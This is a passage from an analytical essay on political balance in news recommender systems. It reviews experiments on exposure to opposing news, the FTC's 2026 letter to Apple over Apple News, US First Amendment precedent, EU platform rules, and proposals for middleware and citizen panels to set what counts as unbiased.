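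Changing the feed exposes most users to only a little more political content from opposing sources. Based on averages reported by Nyhan and colleagues, treated users saw about 71 posts a day from opposing sources, compared with about 55 for other users. Only about 7 per cent of what a typical Facebook user sees is political. If that share applied to these posts, the treatment added about one political post a day from opposing sources. A recommender may increase exposure even less, since readers in the Blendle trial usually opened none of the opinion pieces recommended to them.

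Short experiments usually measure attitudes straight after the last article, when any effect should be largest. Field experiments measure them after weeks or months, but even three months is short compared with the years over which people form their political views. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect effects that built up before their study or that would take years to appear.

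Some readers may have little room to change. *Exposure to partisan news and its impact on social polarization* (2024) reports that recent studies of partisan news found limited or no effects, partly because few people see such news and those who do already tend to hold extreme views. *Media Measurement Matters*, which used browsing records, also found little change in attitude among people with polarised news diets. The change it did find came mostly from sources on their own side.

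Backlash therefore looks uncommon, at least in response to news. The clearest case involves Republicans who saw tweets from prominent liberals for a month in 2017. The German estimate for people with extreme politics also suggests backlash, but the effect is small. An editor who avoids showing opposing news for fear of hardening readers' opinions is relying on a result that the news experiments haven't reproduced.

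### If no minds change

These results give little reason to expect balanced lists to cure polarisation. Opposing news did reduce dislike of the other party on Facebook, but only by a few hundredths of a standard deviation. The experiment on X suggests that showing fewer hostile posts may be a more promising way to reduce that dislike than showing both sides.

People who value diversity as information have less reason to be disappointed. If the engineer reads the best case against the immigration bill, understands it and still supports the bill, the deliberative recommender has done what it could. The useful test is whether he can now explain his opponents' reasons or answer factual questions about the bill, not whether he changed his mind. The Fox experiment found this kind of learning, but Heitz and colleagues only asked people to rate their own political knowledge and interest. A trial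 that gave readers a diverse list and then quizzed them would be more informative than another trial that measures polarisation.

However, exposure to opposing views may reduce political participation. *Media Diversity Policies for the Public* analysed five waves of surveys from the 2008 American presidential campaign. People who consumed a lot of both liberal and conservative news knew more about politics but took part in it less. This was not an experiment, so something else about these people may explain the pattern. If consuming both kinds of news did lower participation, a list that suits the deliberative model could work against the participatory one.

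Deliberative democrats could add that they recommend discussion as well as reading. Ludwig and colleagues cite an experiment by James Fishkin and others in which people with strong views became less polarised after discussing political issues in groups. Someone who reads two articles on a phone gets no reply to their own views and can stop reading at any time.

Another view is that people have a right to be heard, whatever effect they have on readers. On this view, the woman who wrote angrily about living apart from her husband still deserves attention even if the engineer reads her article and is unmoved. Null results don't count against this view, but a backlash might. If her article made readers more hostile to immigrants, recommending it would harm the people it was meant to help. *It ain't easy* gives some reassurance, because it found that featuring minorities more often had little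 effect on tolerance in either direction, though it tested this over only a single session.

Defenders of one-sided lists who appeal to autonomy can use the same results to argue that, if a reader's news diet hardly changes how they treat other people, there is less reason to interfere with it for other people's sake. But the results also give these defenders less reason to fear that a nudge towards diverse news will change a reader's politics without their consent.

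One-sided lists may be harmful. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they warn that an increase might polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them. Ludwig and colleagues did increase it, and people at the political centre became more extreme after only five articles. A company worried about polarisation might therefore do better to stop its recommender from narrowing moderate readers' lists than to send opposing articles to committed partisans.

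## Who should decide what counts as unbiased?

A news recommender needs a baseline for what counts as unbiased, and every baseline favours somebody, so it matters who picks it. Governments, the publishers and platforms that run recommenders, individual readers and panels of citizens all have some claim to make that choice. They differ in their right to decide, how much they know, and how much damage they could do by abusing the power.

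In principle, governments have the strongest right to decide because voters can remove them, unlike Apple's editors. But what people read also wins or loses votes for the governing party. The dispute over Apple News is the clearest recent test of what an American government can do.

### The letter to Apple

On 11 February 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson posted on X a three-page letter to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. President Trump had already shared a New York Post article about the Media Research Center's (MRC's) counts, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). Ferguson encouraged Cook to review Apple's terms of service, check that Apple News was consistent with them and, if it was not, "take corrective action swiftly". He did not announce an investigation.

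Ferguson conceded that the FTC is "not the speech police" and can't make Apple take a political position. His theory is about honesty. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC press release quotes three ways in which promoting or suppressing articles for their politics might break it:

1. It contradicts the company's terms of service.
2. It goes against what consumers reasonably expect, so that keeping quiet about it is a material omission.
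3. It causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

The first two are forms of deception, and the third is unfairness. The FTC generally calls a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. If Apple falsely advertised that half its political stories came from each side, someone who chose the app for that reason would have much the same complaint as a person who bought mislabelled food.

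Supporters of the letter also point to Apple's reach. David Bozell, the MRC's president, argues that Apple curates what millions of people see as news while presenting itself as neutral. He therefore considers leaving out some viewpoints more than a minor editorial choice. Senator Blackburn adds that the app comes preinstalled on Apple's devices. On this view, Ferguson is asking Apple to be open about a choice that its users can't see.

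### What did Apple promise?

In *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling*, Gilman (2026) looked for a promise of neutrality in Apple's terms and found none. Apple's terms disclaim all warranties, including any warranty of accuracy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes a clause under which a dissatisfied user's only remedy is to stop using the service.

The second route depends on what consumers expect from Top Stories. One reader may assume that it gives each side equal space, while another may assume that it shows the day's most reliable reporting. The FTC would need evidence of which expectation is common and would have to decide whether Apple's list met it. The unfairness route looks weaker still, because a reader who dislikes Apple's choices can open another app or go straight to a publisher.

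Gilman accepts that a deception case could succeed if a company's practice differed sharply from specific claims in its marketing. This is the soundest part of Ferguson's theory, but it wouldn't give Apple's critics what they want, because Apple could leave Top Stories unchanged and protect itself by announcing that its editors don't aim for political balance.

The FTC has turned down a similar complaint from the left. In 2004 the advocacy groups MoveOn and Common Cause asked it to stop Fox News from using the slogan "Fair and Balanced". The president of Common Cause said that Fox had no legal duty to be fair and balanced, only a duty not to market itself that way (NextTV, *FTC Shies Away from 'Fair and Balanced' Flap*). In an FTC statement, Timothy Muris, the chairman at the time, replied that the agency couldn't assess the petition without assessing the news itself, "a task the First Amendment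 leaves to the American people". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025) has since applied his reasoning to platforms, arguing that the FTC can't tell whether a company moderates "fairly" without judging the speech it moderates.

Muris's objection has less force against a precise claim. If Apple promised as many stories from right-leaning outlets as from left-leaning ones, as rated by AllSides, an official could count them. Nobody can check a promise to be "unbiased" until someone chooses a baseline, and under Ferguson's theory the FTC might choose it.

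### The First Amendment objection

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Texas law banned doing so based on viewpoint. Trade associations for the platforms sued, and two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions.

The Supreme Court sent both cases back without striking the laws down, because the lower courts had considered only feeds such as Facebook's and not the other services the laws might cover, such as direct messages. But five of the nine justices also joined an opinion reasoning that a company expresses itself when it compiles other people's speech into a product of its own, as a newspaper editor does. They relied on a 1974 case in which the Court rejected a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised.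 Texas wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms, and the justices held that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

If a future court follows that reasoning, the government cannot order Apple to balance its list. Apple News is, if anything, an easier case than Facebook, because Apple's editors pick the Top Stories by hand. The Texas law didn't cover sites that consist mainly of news their users didn't write, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

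The decision has limits, though. Justice Alito, in an opinion that two colleagues joined, called the passage about feeds "nonbinding dicta", remarks that later courts need not follow. The digital rights group EFF points out that the Court left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies none of the company's own standards. A recommender that only maximises predicted clicks might therefore have a weaker claim to protection than an editor. EPIC, a privacy organisation, stresses that the government may still regulate curation for other valid reasons. In 1997, for example, the Court upheld rules that made cable companies carry local television stations, because the rules were meant to preserve free broadcasting and not to change the mix of opinions.

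*Moody* also concerned laws that regulated what companies carried, while Ferguson's letter concerns what they tell consumers. He is right that the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. But the precedents he cites are quite different from choosing news stories. One involved lawyers who agreed to refuse work until their pay rose, and another involved advertisements claiming that pomegranate juice treated disease. Gilman accepts both decisions but doubts that either applies to an editor's choice of stories.

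### From the Fairness Doctrine to informal pressure

The United States once required balance from broadcasters under the Fairness Doctrine. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Red Lion* (1969) because frequencies were scarce. The R Street Institute's *The Federal Trade Commission Should Not Be the Ideological Speech Police* recounts that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, abandoned the rule in 1987 under the Reagan administration, which objected to making broadcasters carry particular speech. Scarcity would be a poor reason to revive the rule for apps, since a phone can hold dozens of them.

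Broadcasters still have weaker protection than newspapers, and the current FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, used this in March 2026 when he warned that stations running "hoaxes and news distortions" could lose their licences. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The New Jawboning* (2026) argues that courts should reconsider *Red Lion* and that Congress should narrow both agencies' powers, because vague powers let officials press for changes they could not openly order, a practice lawyers call jawboning. Gilman, who works at the same centre, notes that it also happened under President Biden and earlier presidents.

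The FTC's treatment of other organisations suggests how an agency could misuse the power to police bias. In May 2025 the FTC demanded extensive records from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, and from NewsGuard, whose reliability scores are used in several studies of news recommendation. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) covers both cases. A federal judge blocked the demand to Media Matters that August, calling the case a "straightforward First Amendment violation", and an appeals court refused to lift the block. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and then sued the FTC.

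The FTC has denied retaliating. In its order on NewsGuard's petition, it argued that the company had not shown the elements of a retaliation claim. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had colluded to boycott certain media. In April 2026 it withdrew both demands, telling the courts that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter.

The FTC placed a condition on the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic that bars the combined company from using outside ratings of news, and NewsGuard is still fighting it. The first draft had no such clause, according to the R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*. Newsmax, a conservative channel with a low NewsGuard score, had asked the FTC to extend the condition to NewsGuard. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's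 lawyer at an October 2026 hearing about what harm the company had suffered.

The merger condition matters for news recommendation because reliability is one of the competing baselines for what counts as unbiased. A government that wants different recommendations can pressure the recommender, but it can also weaken the people whose reliability ratings would justify the current recommendations.

By early December 2026, the FTC had not publicly brought a case against Apple. On 30 November, Bozell requested a further investigation and questioned whether Apple's practices match its terms and public statements, according to Cornelio. The same day, Apple named 25 news partners for its new Siri assistant, including Newsmax. *Apple Puts Newsmax Inside Siri After Trump's FTC Warning* (Shalev, 2026) discusses this alongside Ferguson's letter, but the timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other.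 Apple may have wanted a broader list anyway, and outsiders usually can't tell whether informal pressure affected a company's decision.

### What European law requires

European governments have more room to promote pluralism. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the European Court of Human Rights expects states to safeguard a range of views in broadcasting. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), it accepted Moldova's decision to revoke the licence of a national television channel that had repeatedly broken a legal duty to give balanced political news. The case concerned a licensed broadcaster, so it doesn't show that a state could demand balance from a newspaper or an app.

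The European Union regulates recommenders mostly through disclosure and choice. The main laws are the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA). Most of the EMFA has applied since August 2025. The table groups the duties these laws impose by who ends up choosing the baseline.

| Duty | Where it applies | Who chooses the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how the ranking works | Online platforms (DSA, Article 27) | The platform |
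| Offer a ranking without profiling | Very large platforms and search engines (DSA, Article 38) | The platform designs it and the reader selects it |
| Assess and reduce risks to media pluralism and public debate | Very large platforms and search engines (DSA, Articles 34 and 35) | The platform, under supervision |
| Give reasons before restricting a media outlet | Very large platforms (EMFA, Article 18) | The platform |
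| Provide a plurality of opinions impartially | Public broadcasters (EMFA, Article 5) | The broadcaster, within its legal remit |

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to explain, in plain language, the main criteria behind its recommendations and why some count more than others. Article 38 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use a profile of the user. A list of the newest posts or a ranking by popularity would qualify, though either could lean entirely to one political side. These rules generally don't cover a newspaper that recommends only its own articles, because they apply to services that publish what their users supply.

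The DSA comes closest to requiring balance in its duty to assess risks. A very large platform must consider whether its design harms the freedom and pluralism of the media, and may have to change its recommender if it does. But the DSA sets no target mix of opinions. Supporters can say that this keeps officials from dictating content, and critics can say that a vague duty backed by fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover invites the same informal pressure as Ferguson's letter. Members of Congress made that criticism a week before the letter, at a hearing held to attack the DSA for pressing American companies to restrict speech. The R Street Institute accuses the US government of now doing what it condemned the EU for.

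Enforcement so far has mainly concerned disclosure and choice. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it, because the apps kept switching them back. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The following month it extended a separate inquiry into X to cover how the company managed the risks of its recommender, not whether its feed has the right political balance.

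These duties suit regulators because an official can verify that a setting exists and stays on without taking a position on a political issue such as immigration. The data access that the DSA promises researchers could also help outsiders measure ranking bias, which they cannot do for Apple News.

### Editors and platforms

If governments shouldn't choose the baseline, the obvious alternative is to let whoever runs the recommender choose it. Editors know which story is new, which source has been wrong before and which dull report will matter next week. They can also decide within minutes, which no survey or court can. Their independence also protects readers, because an editor who doesn't have to please a minister can publish what the minister would rather hide.

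The case is strongest for a newspaper with a known outlook. A conservative paper that recommends conservative columns misleads nobody, and readers who dislike it can buy another. The case is weaker for a company that controls the phone on which people read. Apple's editors didn't win their position by persuading readers of a political outlook, and most users have probably never thought about who they are. Still, the weakness of Apple's claim to choose for everyone doesn't give the government a better one. The Cato Institute's writer, who used to work on content policy at Meta, thinks large platforms have historically favoured left-wing viewpoints but defends their right to do so.

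Public broadcasters are in a different position because the public pays for them and the law gives them a task. The BBC's charter, for example, requires impartial news. A duty to balance is easier to justify for these broadcasters because the state created them for that purpose and the duty doesn't bind private speakers. They still have to turn the duty into a ranking. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) describes how Swedish Radio's journalists label stories according to public service goals and its algorithm uses the labels. This leaves the judgment to people who have read or made the story, though they may share blind spots.

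Abuse is still possible, because a government that appoints the broadcaster's managers or sets its budget can influence the news without changing the algorithm. The EMFA therefore combines the duty of impartiality with rules on independent appointments and stable funding.

### Readers who choose their own algorithm

A third answer is that nobody should decide for everyone. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2020 that platforms open their rankings to "middleware", software from other companies that sits between the platform and the reader. The reader would choose a provider to score the available stories, and the platform would display them in order of score. One reader might choose a newspaper she trusts, another a church or a fact-checking group. The social network Bluesky already lets people choose feeds that other users have built.

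This is the practical form of the "algorithmic pluralism" that campaigners called for in 2024. It goes further than the DSA, which, as Meese and Herbertson observe, only lets users accept the personalised system or opt out. The argument for middleware is that a baseline is legitimate if the reader has agreed to it. Middleware also reduces the damage from abuse, since a provider that starts favouring a party loses only its own users.

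The evidence does not clearly support the usual objection that readers will choose narrower feeds and that society will lose whatever common news it still has. In the experiment that gave readers sliders for slant, most made their lists more moderate, but they had volunteered for the study and had to look at their settings. People with the narrowest news habits may be the least likely to pick a broad provider.

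Readers also know their own preferences better than they know what is on offer. Someone who installs a ranking called "Balanced News" can't easily find out what its makers count as balanced or which stories it leaves out. A good ranking may also need the reader's history, and a political campaign could offer a free ranking to collect that data. So middleware would need honest labels and privacy rules, and regulators would again have a role, but only in enforcing them.

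Many readers will never choose a list for themselves. Suppose the default list has an average slant of −0.69, like Apple's, and a tenth of readers switch to one that averages zero. The average across all readers moves only to −0.62. Someone must still set the default, and that choice will determine what most readers see.

### Citizens as judges

Citizens could help decide what counts as unbiased. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO already uses an app to ask thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched, and gives their answers some weight in its recommender. Meese and Herbertson want to go further and have a sample of the whole population, not just people who watched a programme, judge a sample of all the news.

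Their plan begins with every article that News.com.au, one of Australia's most visited news sites, publishes in a month. Software measures each headline in three main ways. "Prominence" is how often people look up the headline's names on Wikipedia, "sentiment" is how emotional its language is, and "surprise" covers unusual combinations of words and signs of clickbait. A clustering program groups similar articles, and the researchers draw some from every group to cover the full variety.

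People in a nationally representative survey then rate a few of these articles, chosen at random. They judge how much each article interests them and how well it serves the public interest, and they answer questions about their civic attitudes. A model learns which features go with high ratings from different kinds of people, and predicts scores for unrated articles. A recommender could then add the predicted score to its ranking formula, much as Aftenposten added personal relevance.

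The proposal offers an attractive answer to the question of legitimacy because its sample includes people who never read the site and would never write to an editor. But in 2025, Meese and Herbertson had nearly finished the questionnaire and the collection of articles and had not yet run the survey, so nobody knew whether headline features could predict public value.

Even if they can, the score doesn't measure political balance. The model would give much the same score to two headlines that name the same minister in the same tone, even if one article defends a tax and the other attacks it. The model could help a recommender show more news that matters, but the recommender would need another rule for choosing which sides to show.

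Averages can also hide what matters to a minority. Suppose four-fifths of people rate a story about a remote town's water supply 2 out of 5, and the remaining fifth, who live in such places, rate it 5. Its average of 2.6 puts it below a story that everyone rates 3. Meese and Herbertson hope to avoid this by keeping separate scores for groups with different civic outlooks. That is sensible, but somebody must still decide how much each group's score counts. The researchers also give respondents a description of the public interest, drawn partly from Australian law, so experts influence the answers. And people may rate a story as important because that seems the respectable answer.

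Citizens might do better at choosing the baseline itself. An assembly drawn by lot could spend a few weekends hearing the arguments for equal space, for accuracy and for the reader's own taste, and then recommend a default for a public broadcaster. Its members wouldn't need to win elections or sell advertising. But they would depend on whoever selects the speakers and writes the questions, and voters couldn't remove members of the assembly. The majority might also prefer its own side's news, a problem that Stray's rule of equal approval tries to solve by counting each side's verdict separately.

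### Dividing the decision

The risk of abuse is lower when different people have the power to choose a baseline, to check that a recommender follows it, and to switch to another. A private company could choose its own baseline and state it precisely enough to test. For example, it could say that it picks Top Stories for accuracy and does not try to balance them politically. A regulator could then check the company's records against that statement without judging whether accuracy was the right aim. Readers who wanted equal space for each political side could select another ranking, and a public broadcaster could ask a citizens' panel what its default should be.

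This would not satisfy someone who thinks a dominant app should present every side, since the company could announce a one-sided policy and follow it. The remedy would have to come from competition, public media or a legal duty to balance coverage. *Moody* suggests that US courts would reject such a duty for a private app.
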